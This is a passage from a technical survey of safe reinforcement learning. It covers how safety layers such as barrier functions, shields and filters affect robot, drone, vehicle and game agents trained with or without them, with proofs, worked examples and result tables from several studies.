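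Other researchers have since adapted the method. *HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a humanoid robot that carries heavy loads. A runtime layer would have required a simplified model of the robot and a solver running alongside the network. In simulation, adding the barrier function to training improved the paper's combined measure of balance by 35.7%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* uses a distance loss instead of an extra reward.

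A barrier function that checks only the next step can detect danger too late. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) instead bases its safety calculation on a prediction of what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill. A reward based on this prediction can penalise an action well before a collision is close.

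### Teaching the agent the layer's corrections

Penalties give the agent feedback on the actions it proposes, but only in states the safety layer allows it to reach. To cover the other states, Gadipudi and colleagues train the policy to imitate the safety layer's output, a technique called *distillation*.

The idea has a precedent in imitation learning. *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Yue and Ames, 2022) gives conditions under which a network that imitates a safe controller has a safety guarantee, weaker than the controller's and dependent on the learning error. The paper demonstrates this in simulation with a pendulum and a car that used camera images.

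In the new method, training has two parts that run side by side.

**Learning from executed actions.** The robots explore with the layer on. The algorithm stores only the actions they execute and learns values from them. It uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which, unlike ordinary Q-learning, never estimates the value of an action missing from the data. IQL estimates what the better recorded actions achieve by giving an error a weight of 0.7 when the estimate is too low for a recorded action and 0.3 when it is too high. If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 10 points, the estimate is 7 instead of the average of 5.

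The policy then learns to copy the executed actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than the estimate. Actions that the layer corrected also receive extra weight, up to six times as much for the largest corrections.

**Imitating the layer near collisions.** At each update, the algorithm also assembles 256 states, most of which the robots have not visited. About 40% place robots within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or each other, and heading towards it. Another 30% are recorded states with random changes, and the rest are unchanged recorded states. For each state, a simple controller proposes moving towards the goal, the safety layer corrects the proposal, and the policy learns to produce the corrected action.

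No robot executes any of these actions, so the extra training cannot cause a collision. The layer needs information about all robots to compute its corrections, but the policy learns to reproduce those corrections from what each robot can sense nearby. After training, the robots need neither the layer nor communication with each other.

The policy still never experiences a crash. It learns what the layer would do, including any unnecessary caution. The layer must also compute a sensible correction for an artificial state, which requires a good model of how the robots move.

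### From imitation error to collision probability

Gadipudi and colleagues prove that good imitation limits the risk of collisions. The proof follows the barrier function h, which is zero at the edge of a safety margin of width ρ. A collision occurs only when h falls below −ρ. Let the *excess* ν be the amount by which the policy's action breaks the layer's speed limit. Then, for time steps of length Δt,

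h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h(now) − Δt · ν.

The factor 1 − αΔt shrinks the effect of old errors over time. If the excess never exceeds some value ν, then h never falls below −ν/α, however long the robots run. With the researchers' settings of α = 3 and ρ = 0.075 metres for obstacles, an excess that stays below 0.225 metres per second cannot cause a collision with an obstacle.

A neural network may occasionally make a larger error, so the researchers also limit the probability of a collision. For any one obstacle and any one time step,

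collision probability ≤ C · (average of ν² over the distillation states) / (αρ)².

The average of ν² is in turn bounded above by the imitation error plus a term for states where even the safety layer cannot satisfy its own rule.

The *coverage assumption* is that the deployed robots visit no group of states more than C times as often as the distillation process samples it. If one kind of encounter makes up 1% of deployed states but only 0.1% of distillation states, C must be at least 10. If that encounter occurs in deployment but never in distillation, no value of C is large enough, and the formula provides no guarantee.

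The formula explains what makes the policy safer, but it is too loose to certify a robot. If C = 1 and the typical excess is 0.05 metres per second, about what the researchers measured for one of their better policies, the limit is 0.05²/0.225², or about 5% per step. Over 20 steps this adds up to about 100%, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. The policy they measured collided in only 0.7% of episodes.

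The researchers checked each step of the argument on 75 trained policies and found no violations. Among the 21 policies for robots that can change speed instantly, those with lower imitation errors tended to collide less. But the formula for collision probability applies only to these robots. For robots with momentum, the proof has an extra error term that can use up most of the safety margin, so the researchers rely on tests instead. Both the comparison of components and the drone flights used policies for robots with momentum.

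### Results without the layer

To find out which part of the method matters, Gadipudi and colleagues trained five versions of it with three robots and four obstacles. They tested each version without the safety layer in the same setting and then, without further training, with 16 robots and two obstacles. Each result covers three training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
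|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| IQL alone | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

The collision rate is the share of episodes with at least one collision, while the goal rate is the share of individual robots that reached their goals. The robots trained with SAC alone nearly always reached their goals but collided on the way.

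Learning from executed actions alone reduced the collision rate from 98.3% to 8.0%. But with distillation added, SAC also had no collisions when there were three robots. Distillation is therefore the main reason the method is safe. With 16 robots, distillation alone resulted in fewer collisions than the full method, but fewer robots reached their goals.

Performance and safety also depend on the balance between imitation and reward. Cutting the distillation weight to a fifth of its usual value raised the share of robots reaching their goals in the familiar three-robot setting from 93.4% to 97.9%, still without collisions. With 16 robots, however, the same change raised collisions from 7% to 36%. Doubling the usual weight reduced collisions in the 16-robot setting to 1.3% and left the goal rate at 99.6%.

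Across all training settings, policies that used only nearby information had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Policies with a full view of the scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles. The type of network probably explains most of this difference, although Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer. The two groups of policies used different types of network, and the local policy's network still had no collisions when the researchers gave it an unlimited sensing range.

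Policies trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With 20 robots and random starting points and goals, 3.3% of episodes included a collision. The 16-robot results in the table come from a harder test in which all robots start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. In that test, the policy's actions differed much more from the layer's corrections than they had with three robots. Crowds of 16 were rare or absent in the distillation data, a gap that the coverage assumption rules out.

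### The comparison with CBF-RL

Gadipudi and colleagues also compared their method with CBF-RL. With a single robot, the two methods performed similarly, and CBF-RL had collisions in at most 4% of episodes. With three robots that had momentum, CBF-RL had collisions in 23% to 67% of episodes. In the scenes with four obstacles, at most 12% of its robots reached their goals.

The researchers ran this comparison themselves, in a setting CBF-RL was not designed for. Yang and colleagues had used PPO to train single robots with one safety constraint at a time. The researchers instead used SAC with several robots and many constraints, and they chose the size of the extra reward after trying three values in one training run each.

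Even with the layer on, only 0% to 13% of the robots reached their goals in the four-obstacle scenes, so the low goal rate also did not come from removing the layer. The robots had not learned the task. Gadipudi and colleagues suggest that the penalties discouraged the robots from approaching anything, and every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something. This version of CBF-RL did not scale to teams, but another version might.

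### Flights with small drones

The researchers then flew three or five small Crazyflie drones at a fixed height without the safety layer. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching another drone or an obstacle. Both flights with five drones succeeded, although the policy had trained with three.

In the remaining flight, the obstacles stood in a tight row and two drones met in the central opening. The policy steered them towards each other until they touched. The drones followed their commands accurately, so the error came from the policy.

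The flights were easier than normal operation. Motion-capture cameras measured the drones' positions, a computer on the ground ran the policy, and the drones flew a slowed-down version of the simulated task. The policy treated the obstacles, stacks of buckets with a radius of 16 centimetres, as if their radius were 30 centimetres. In three of the flights, the obstacles were virtual. Eighteen flights, with one contact, are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

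### The guarantee that disappears with the layer

With the layer on, the safety proof does not depend on the policy. The agent stays in the safe set as long as it starts there, the model is correct, and the layer can always find an acceptable action. This property is called *forward invariance*. It holds even if the policy no longer avoids a danger it was trained to avoid, or if the agent meets a situation that did not occur in training.

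None of these training methods is proven to produce an agent whose own actions will always keep it in the safe set once the layer is removed. Wagener and colleagues bound the probability of failure, but only for an agent that has almost perfectly solved the modified task. Yang and colleagues prove that their layer remains approximately valid when a simulator moves in small time steps, but their proof applies to actions the layer has corrected, so it covers training and not the deployed policy. Gadipudi and colleagues come closest to a guarantee for the policy itself, but it depends on the imitation error and on coverage of the states the robots will meet.

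Engineers can avoid some of the drawbacks of a layer without giving up this guarantee. Xu and colleagues split the safety calculation among the vehicles, so each corrects its own actions after a single exchange of positions and routes. This removes the central computer, but the vehicles still need reliable communication without delays. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds the safety constraints into the network, so its output satisfies them without a separate solver. The method still requires a valid barrier function and the information to evaluate it.

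Gadipudi and colleagues propose a monitor for robots that have to act on local information alone. Each robot can calculate its own share of the excess ν without solving the safety layer's optimisation problem, so it could detect when its policy breaks the safety rule. The researchers plan to use these measurements to decide which states need more distillation.

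## Training without a safety layer and adding one at deployment

Engineers who plan to deploy an agent with a safety layer can train the agent without one, letting it fail freely in a simulator, and add the layer once training is finished. In the highway experiment, agents trained this way performed about as well under the layer as the better of the two agents that had trained with it. Other experiments contradict this result, and a theorem from imitation learning shows that adding the layer after training can make performance much worse in the worst case.

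### The case for adding the layer last

In *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), a simulated drone trained without a safety layer broke its limits in 83% of training steps. That would be unacceptable on a real drone, but in simulation crashes do no damage, and the agent gets plenty of experience with states that a safety layer would have kept it from reaching.

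Training without the layer also takes less computing time. A safety check that is fast enough for one decision at a time can be too slow for millions of training steps. In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) needed about 1.5 seconds to compute the full set of safe actions for one traffic situation. In the drone study, a training step took 2.3 milliseconds without the layer and 12 to 15 with it. The layer adds proportionally less time when the simulator itself is slow. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched to a simulator that included the drone's internal software, the layer lengthened each step by only about 14%.

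A policy trained without a safety layer is not adapted to any particular one, so engineers can tighten the layer after finding an error in its model, or use the same policy on machines with different limits. An agent trained with a layer has adjusted to when and how that layer intervenes, and may need retraining if the layer changes.

### What changes when the layer comes on

The main objection is that adding a safety layer at deployment changes the effects of the agent's actions. During training, a car that steers towards a narrow gap moves into it, but in deployment the layer blocks the move and the car stays in its lane. If the policy depends only on the current traffic, it will keep proposing the same lane change, even though slowing down to find a larger gap would work better.

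Adding a safety layer only at deployment can cause *chattering* when the controls are continuous. The agent repeatedly pushes towards a limit and the layer pushes it back, so the machine shakes or swerves. Interventions can also take the agent to states it never visited in training, where its policy is untested. An agent trained with the layer experiences the interventions and their consequences, so it can learn to plan around them.

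### Linear and quadratic error in imitation learning

Geiger and Straehle studied imitation learning, where an agent learns to reproduce the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator, such as a human driver. They worked out how much worse an agent can perform when it gets the safety layer only at deployment than when it also has the layer in training.

Let T be the number of steps in a run. The imitation error ε measures how much the agent and the demonstrator differ in how often they visit each state and take each action there, averaged over the run. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never take the same action in the same state. Each state has a cost of at most c, and we want to know how much the agent's total cost differs from the demonstrator's.

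For the agent that trained with the layer,

difference in cost ≤ 2εTc.

This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the total cost is T times the average cost per step, and the average can differ by at most 2εc. With ε = 0.01, c = 1 and T = 100 steps, the total cost can differ by at most 2 points.

If the layer comes on only at test time, ε describes how the agent behaved before the layer started changing its actions. Geiger and Straehle prove a weaker limit for this case:

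difference in cost ≤ (4ε/ν) · T²c,

where ν is the share of time the demonstrator spends in its rarest state. Every step can push the agent a little further from the demonstrator's usual states, by at most 4ε/ν. After t steps the gap can be t times as large, and adding up these gaps over the whole run gives a total that grows with T².

To show that quadratic growth can really happen, they construct an example with a car that follows another car. It has four main states:

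1. The car follows at a safe distance, as the demonstrator always does.
2. It is still at that distance but going too fast.
3. It is too close to the car in front, which is unsafe.
4. It is on the side strip.

The agent loses 1 point per step in every state except state 1. At each step in state 1, it accelerates by mistake with a small probability δ and enters state 2. Without a safety layer, its momentum then carries it into state 3, but it has learned to brake and return to state 1. The detour takes three steps, including one on the way back.

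With the layer on, the car may not enter state 3, and the only safe action left in state 2 is to move to the side strip. The agent never visited the strip in training and has not learned how to leave it, so it stays there until the end of the run. If δ is 1 in 1,000, the formulas from the proof give these average costs:

| Steps in the run | Cost without a layer | Cost with the layer added at test time |
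|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 9,001 |

Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps doubles the cost without a layer but nearly quadruples it with one. In very long runs, the agent spends almost all its time on the strip, and the cost grows linearly again because it cannot exceed 1 point per step. An agent trained with the layer would have ended up on the strip during training, and could have learned to return to its lane or to avoid the mistake that led there.

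The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, a demonstrator that always acts safely, and a layer that changes only actions the demonstrator never takes. It also assumes that both agents reach the same error ε in training. This last assumption favours training with the layer, because a layer can make Geiger and Straehle's already unstable training method less stable, as they acknowledge. If the agent trained with the layer ends up with a larger ε, its linear limit gives it less of an advantage.

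The quadratic limit is also very loose. In the example, ε is about 0.004 and ν is 1, so the limit for 100 steps is 160 points. The actual loss is 4.9 points, and no policy could lose more than 100. If the demonstrator spent only a thousandth of its time in some state, the limit would be a thousand times higher.

Geiger and Straehle also tested the two approaches on about 1,500 car trajectories from highD, the dataset used in the highway experiment. They used two types of policy and measured how far each agent strayed from the human driver's path over four seconds.

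| Training and test | Average displacement | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Layer in both | 0.57–0.60 | 0% |
| Layer only in the test | 0.59–0.60 | 0% |
| No layer | 0.44–0.47 | 11–13% |

Using a safety layer made the imitation noticeably less accurate, but adding it only at deployment gave nearly the same accuracy as training with it. Geiger and Straehle call the gap between the two narrow and point out that their theorem describes the worst case. Errors also had only four seconds to build up.

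### How far the theorem applies to reinforcement learning

A reward-maximising agent can also end up in states that are reached only through an intervention, but it has probably seen more of its environment than an imitator, which learns to stay where the demonstrator goes. A reinforcement-learning agent starts out acting more or less at random and might visit the side strip hundreds of times before it can follow another car. If it learns to leave the strip within a few steps, each mistake reduces its reward only for those steps, and the total loss is again linear in the length of the episode.

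The theorem is too optimistic for reinforcement learning in another respect. Its demonstrator is always safe, so a perfect imitator would never trigger the layer and would perform just as well with it on. In reinforcement learning, the best policy for a reward function may be unsafe, especially if the reward doesn't penalize breaking the limits. Even an agent that has learned this policy perfectly will then keep triggering the layer.

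### The drone that trained with and without its layer

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied such a case. Their simulated drone had to fly a figure eight in five seconds, but the space it was allowed to use was 5% smaller than the figure. It could not follow the whole path without breaking a limit. There were also limits on its speed, tilt and rotation. At each of 250 steps the drone earned up to 1 point, depending on how close it was to its target position:

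reward = exp(−2 · distance²)

At half a metre from the target, it earned 0.61 points.

The safety layer was a *model predictive safety filter*, a form of projection. At every step it planned 20 steps ahead and made the smallest change to the agent's action that still left a safe way to continue. The researchers tested three changes to ordinary PPO training, in every combination:

- **Filtering actions:** the layer corrects the agent's actions during training.
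- **Penalising corrections:** the agent loses points in proportion to the squared size of each correction.
- **Safe resets:** episodes start only in states from which the layer can find a safe plan.

Each version was trained five times and tested from 100 starting states with the safety layer on. Filtering almost eliminated violations during training. Penalising corrections made the flight smoother and raised the return, while safe resets raised the return and sped up learning. Combining all three gave the highest return.

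Ordinary PPO needed 2.5 times as many training steps to pass a return of 200 as agents with filtering and safe resets. But with all three changes, each step took about five times as long, so needing fewer steps would not save time on a fast simulator. It would matter much more on a real drone, where every step takes time and a crash is expensive.

*Safety Filtering While Training* then compared the full combination with ordinary training, using penalties of different sizes. The table uses the paper's figures. The last column measures how abruptly the motor commands changed with the layer on, so lower numbers mean smoother flight.

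| Training | Return, layer on | Return, layer off | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No layer, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 |
| No layer, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| No layer, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| All three changes, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| All three changes, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
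| All three changes, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| All three changes, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

Every agent trained without the layer lost between 8 and 22 points when the layer was turned on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues take this as evidence that these agents do not act optimally under the layer. But part of the loss occurs because a drone that is allowed to leave the permitted space can follow the figure more closely than one that is not, regardless of how it was trained.

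The first column gives a fairer comparison because all the agents there had to respect the same limits. The best agent trained with the layer scored 14 points more than the agent trained with neither layer nor penalty. Training with a suitable penalty for violations, but no layer, made up 10 of those 14 points. The remaining difference is less than 2% and is based on five training runs per version, so it could be due to chance. It may also come from the safe resets, which the ordinary agents did not have. Engineers could use the layer to choose safe starting states and then leave it off for the rest of the episode.

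Penalties also reduced chattering. The agent trained with a penalty of 0.1 and no safety layer flew more smoothly than the agent with the highest return, which had trained with the layer. The highest-return agent depended heavily on the layer, and its return fell from 214 to 31 without it. A correction weight of 10 preserved the average return, but agents trained with that weight still broke the limits when they flew without the layer.

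The researchers then tested five versions, all trained in simulation, on a real Crazyflie drone. Each flew a figure eight twice in 15 seconds, for a maximum of 375 points, and repeated the test five times with the layer on.

| Training | Return | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| No layer, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| All three changes, correction weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
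| All three changes, correction weight 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| All three changes, correction weight 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 |

Training with the layer raised the return by 20% over training with neither the layer nor a violation penalty, but by only 1.4% over training with the penalty. The agent with the highest return again flew less smoothly than the one trained with the penalty, this time by 39%.

The gain over the unpenalised agent was larger than in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the layer was more cautious on the real drone, which made the deployed system differ more from the one the agent had trained on. The layer's model fitted the real drone less well than the simulated one, so the layer had to allow for larger errors.

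### Snake and spacecraft docking with the layer on

Könighofer and colleagues found both outcomes in the game Snake. With the safety layer on, their reckless deep Q-learning agent won 913 of 1,000 games after training without it. The agent trained with the strict layer won 906, and the two trained with penalties for blocked corridors won 919 and 925. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

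A simpler Q-learning agent did far worse after training without the layer. It won only 54 of 100 games when the layer was added at deployment, while an agent of the same type that had trained with the layer won 96. The agent knew only its distance to the next apple, so it could not tell a dangerous corridor from a safe one at the same distance, and crashes taught it nothing about danger. The penalty for losing, 100 points compared with the 10 points earned for an apple, changed its estimate of how good it was to be near an apple. Training with the layer prevented crashes, so the agent could learn to collect apples, which was all it could learn from distance alone. The most likely reason the deep network could learn from its crashes is that it had the positions of both snakes, although the two experiments also used different maps and rewards.

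Training with the layer seems to work better in the docking study by Hamilton and colleagues. In two dimensions, with the explicit replacement layer on, PPO agents docked in 67% of episodes if they had trained without it and in 88% if they had trained with it. During training, the agents without the layer were penalised for violations and those with it for interventions. The table also includes the other layers, except for the faulty one that almost no agent could dock with.

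| Task and layer | Trained without layer, layer off | Trained without layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit replacement | 68% | 67% | 88% |
| 2D, implicit replacement | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| 2D, explicit projection | 69% | 68% | 93% |
| 2D, implicit projection | 76% | 78% | 95% |
| 3D, explicit replacement | 89% | 90% | 94% |
| 3D, implicit replacement | 79% | 81% | 89% |
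| 3D, explicit projection | 89% | 88% | 89% |

The first two columns are almost the same, so adding the layer at deployment barely changed these agents' performance. The agents that docked in 67% of episodes with the layer docked in 68% without it. They did worse than the agents trained with the layer because they had learned the task less well, not because of a mismatch between training and deployment.

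Part of the gap is due to chance, since the four 2D groups in the first column differ even though they trained in the same way. With the implicit replacement layer, the agents trained without it succeeded more often. Averaged over the four layers, success with the layer on was 76% after training without it and 87% after training with it. Hamilton and colleagues think the layer helps on-policy methods such as PPO by guiding them towards successes that they then learn from.

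Without penalties, training with the layer was better in all seven rows, by 15 to 47 percentage points. Agents trained with neither the layer nor penalties docked more often once the layer corrected their speed, but less often than agents that had trained with it.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the rewards. Agents that trained without the layer and without a penalty for breaking the limits did clearly worse when the layer was on, both in docking and with the drone. With a suitable penalty, the drone's disadvantage almost disappeared, and the docking agents flew equally well with the layer on or off. Hamilton and colleagues likewise conclude that a well-designed reward matters more than safe exploration.

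The number of interventions matters less than their effect on the task. Projection layers corrected the careful docking agents about 60 to 140 times per episode, but a spacecraft that has to slow down slightly can still reach its target. On the highway, the layer could rule out a lane change the car needed, and the agents reached their goals less often. In the extreme case of Geiger and Straehle's side strip example, one intervention ends all progress.

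A layer in training can also make the task easier to learn, as it did for the simple Snake agent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that training with a sufficiently permissive layer did not reduce final performance. When an agent performs poorly with a layer added only at deployment, researchers can also test it with the layer off to find out whether the cause is poor learning or the late addition of the layer. The docking study allows this comparison, but Könighofer and colleagues did not report it for the simple Snake agent.

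### Choosing the substitute action by looking ahead

If the safety layer blocks the agent's plan, choosing a better substitute action can reduce the loss in performance. A fixed fallback, such as stopping, and a random safe action are both chosen without regard to the agent's goal.

Suppose an agent in a corridor values going forward at 47 points and a detour at 43, but an obstacle now blocks the corridor. The safety layer replaces "forward" with "stop". The agent's values do not change, so it proposes going forward again at every step and never moves.

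The *predictive safety shield*, which Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, propose, solves this by simulating its own interventions. It works with Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also learns a model of the environment and uses it to practise in simulation. The agent trains without a layer. In deployment, the shield does the following at each step:

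1. It checks whether the agent's policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If so, the agent acts as usual.
2. If not, the shield makes a temporary copy of the Q-values for all states the agent could reach within N + 1 steps.
3. It simulates many actions in these states, replaces the unsafe ones as it would in reality, and updates the copied values with the results.
4. The agent picks an action using the updated copy, usually the best one but occasionally a random one. The shield checks this action again before the agent carries it out.

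In the simulation, proposing "forward" in the corridor leaves the agent where it is and loses it 1 point for the lost time. If each update replaces the old value completely and later rewards count in full, the value of "forward" falls by 1 with each update, from 47 to 42 after five. The detour, valued at 43, is now better, so the agent takes it without retraining.

The shield changes only a temporary copy of the agent's values because the obstacle might disappear. If it changed the originals, the agent could keep avoiding a route that had become safe again.

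Jin and colleagues tested the shield in small grid worlds that changed between training and deployment. In one, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. The agent crashed without a safety layer. A layer that only stopped the agent kept it safe, but it never reached the goal. With N = 0, the predictive shield also left it stuck in a loop. With N = 1, the agent found a way around the obstacles, and its routes from several starting points were on average 6% longer than the shortest possible. With N = 2, the excess fell to 5%, but each step took about 50% more computing time. Some of the extra length came from the random actions that help the agent escape loops.

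In the other grid world, a gate was closed for the first few steps. Waiting in front of it happened to be the best strategy, so the simple layer produced the shortest routes, and the predictive shield's routes were about 5% longer. If the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, going around would have been better, but the simple layer would have kept the agent waiting.

Jin and colleagues argue that their method finds the best policy under the layer if the model is complete, the simulation covers every state the agent could reach, there is enough simulated practice, and the environment does not change. Moving obstacles are much harder to handle. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid. A shield that had to keep the agent out of all of them would leave it few routes. The method also works only with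 a limited number of states and actions, so it would need substantial changes before it could control a car or a drone.

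## What safety constraints cost in performance

A safety layer can reduce an agent's return for three reasons, each with its own remedies. In an invented example, a delivery robot works in a warehouse. The best policy without any safety rule earns 10 points per trip, partly by squeezing past workers at high speed. The best policy that never endangers anyone earns 8. The robot's safety layer also blocks some safe routes, so the best policy it allows earns 6. Training does not find that policy, and the robot learns one that earns 5.

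| Loss | Cause | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 8 | The safety rule | A different rule or a better machine, for example one with stronger brakes |
| 8 to 6 | Over-caution | A more permissive layer, based on a more accurate model or a larger safe set |
| 6 to 5 | Incomplete learning | More training, better rewards, intervention penalties, training with the layer that the robot will have in deployment |

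The loss from adding a layer only at deployment belongs in the last row, as does the slower learning that action aliasing causes.

Experiments rarely show the best return an agent could achieve with or without a safety layer. Researchers usually compare an agent trained with a layer to one trained without, and both may be far from their best. Suppose a layer lowers a robot's best achievable return from 10 to 6. If the robot learned a policy worth 4 points without the layer and 5 with it, the layer would seem to improve performance by a point.

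### Why a perfect layer costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that the loss from over-caution can fall to zero. It compares two decision problems. In the *safety-critical* problem, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those with zero probability of ever failing. In the *filtered* problem, the safety layer is part of the environment. The agent may propose any action, but the reward and next state depend on the action that is executed.

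The paper describes the layer it requires as "sufficiently permissive", but the proof assumes a *perfect* layer, which meets two conditions:

- The executed action always keeps the agent in the largest possible safe set.
- If the proposed action already does this, the layer leaves it unchanged.

Three results follow. The agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem. If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered problem, that policy and the layer together come within ε of the best safe policy's return. In the warehouse, a perfect layer would raise the 6 to 8, and further training could bring the robot as close to 8 as its algorithm allows, but the 2 points between 8 and 10 would still be lost.

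The proof rests on the Bellman equation, under which the best value of a state is the highest value among the actions available there. Suppose that braking is worth 4 points to the parking cart and coasting 6, while accelerating is unsafe and the layer replaces it with braking. Then

safety-critical problem: max(4, 6) = 6
filtered problem: max(4, 6, 4) = 6.

The unsafe proposal only duplicates the value of a safe action, and every safe action remains available, so the maximum stays the same. The two problems therefore have the same Bellman equation in every state. With discounting, this equation has only one solution, so the best values are also the same. An over-cautious layer that also replaced coasting with braking would reduce the maximum to 4.

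The choice of safe substitute does not affect this result, because an agent that has learned the best policy can propose the best safe action directly. A poor substitute can still reduce performance while the agent is learning.

For a single task, the layer doesn't have to be perfect. The robot can still earn 8 points if the layer never lets an unsafe action through and never changes the actions of one particular best safe policy. The layer can be overly cautious to any degree in places where that policy never goes. A perfect layer is more useful when engineers want to build it once and reuse it for many tasks, as the researchers recommend.

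### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem compares the agent with the best policy that has no chance of failing, which can be a very cautious standard. If a gust of wind could blow a drone into a wall from anywhere, however rarely, the safe set would be empty. The theorem assumes the safe set is not empty. In practice, engineers set a limit on the disturbances they consider possible. The higher they set this limit, the smaller the safe set becomes and the less reward the best safe policy can get.

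At the Aachen intersections, the layer made the car wait because another driver might ignore the right of way. If drivers really might ignore it, even the best zero-risk policy would have to wait. Most of the loss would then come from the rule, and a layer could be perfect by the theorem's definition and still make the car wait. If drivers never ignore the right of way, the loss comes from over-caution.

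The convergence result also requires the agent to try the relevant actions often enough and use suitable step sizes. The proofs that carry over are mainly for simple methods such as tabular Q-learning, and deep networks usually have no such guarantee. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so an agent could take far longer to approach its best return with the layer than without it.

Finally, the same safety layer has to stay on in deployment, because with action aliasing, a policy that is optimal in the filtered problem can still output unsafe actions.

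### Testing the theorem with a simulated car

The experiments used a small two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In one task, the car drives to a goal past four pillars. In the other, it earns points for driving fast along a circle inside a square of walls.

Both safety layers used a fallback policy that had learned to avoid collisions. One layer relied on a neural network's estimate of whether an action was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car could stop safely. The comparison agents had no safety layer. One used SAC, and any collision ended its episode. The other used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations.

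Over five training runs per method, agents with the simulating layer had no violations in either task. Agents with the neural estimate had some, but fewer than agents without a layer. In the goal task, SAC agents earned about the same reward with and without a layer. In the circle task, agents with the simulating layer learned much faster and earned significantly more reward than all the others.

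That advantage must come from learning, because SAC agents without a layer could have used any safe policy and received the same reward for it, but they did not find one as good. The researchers suggest that the circle task rewards speed near the walls, so free exploration leads to many crashes, whereas many routes to the goal are safe anyway. The results fit the theorem but do not test it directly, because the researchers did not know how much reward the best safe policy could get.

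### Faster learning in earlier experiments

Dalal and colleagues found in 2018 that a safety layer can speed up learning. They trained agents with DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous actions, on four tasks. In two tasks, a ball follows a moving target along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, a spaceship has to reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. They trained ten agents per task for each method.

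With the safety layer, no agent ever broke a limit, and agents learned much faster on all four tasks. The spaceship learned to reach its target only with the layer. It earned 1,000 points at the target and nothing elsewhere, and every collision sent it back to the start, so without the layer it seldom got far enough to find the reward. Penalties for coming close to the walls made this worse. Dalal and colleagues tried starting the penalty at six different distances, but none eliminated violations on any task.

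These tasks favoured the layer. The ball's target always appeared between 0.2 and 0.8 on each axis, and the layer let the ball move freely between 0.1 and 0.9, so neither the safety rule nor the layer's extra margin kept the ball from its target. The experiments could therefore show how a layer affects learning, but not how much it reduces performance when the best route is unsafe.

The kind of intervention also affects learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski et al., 2023) benchmarked masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three prevented every safety violation. Replacement with a random safe action gave the highest average return, and penalising the agent for interventions improved training further.

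Random replacement helps exploration more than projection does, because it spreads its substitutes over the whole range of safe actions. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of that range, so the agent tries actions at the edge far more often than those inside it.

Some of the difference between masking and replacement in this benchmark may come from the masking method, which excludes some safe actions. No method for masking continuous actions existed, so Krasowski and colleagues created a simple one that shrinks the agent's whole range of actions to a safe range with the same centre. For the parking cart, accelerations from −1 to +0.5 were safe, but a range centred on zero would shrink to between −0.5 and +0.5, which rules out hard braking.

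The ranking may not hold for other tasks either. Krasowski and colleagues cite an energy management study in which a fixed backup controller did better than random safe actions. Both of their own tasks reward the agent for staying near a safe resting position, so the safety rule itself should have reduced performance only slightly here, too.

### Three ways to learn a safety layer

Dalal and colleagues trained a model to predict only how an action affects the next step. Three studies from 2026 use a learned safety layer that accounts for effects further ahead, and the policy is trained with that layer in place.

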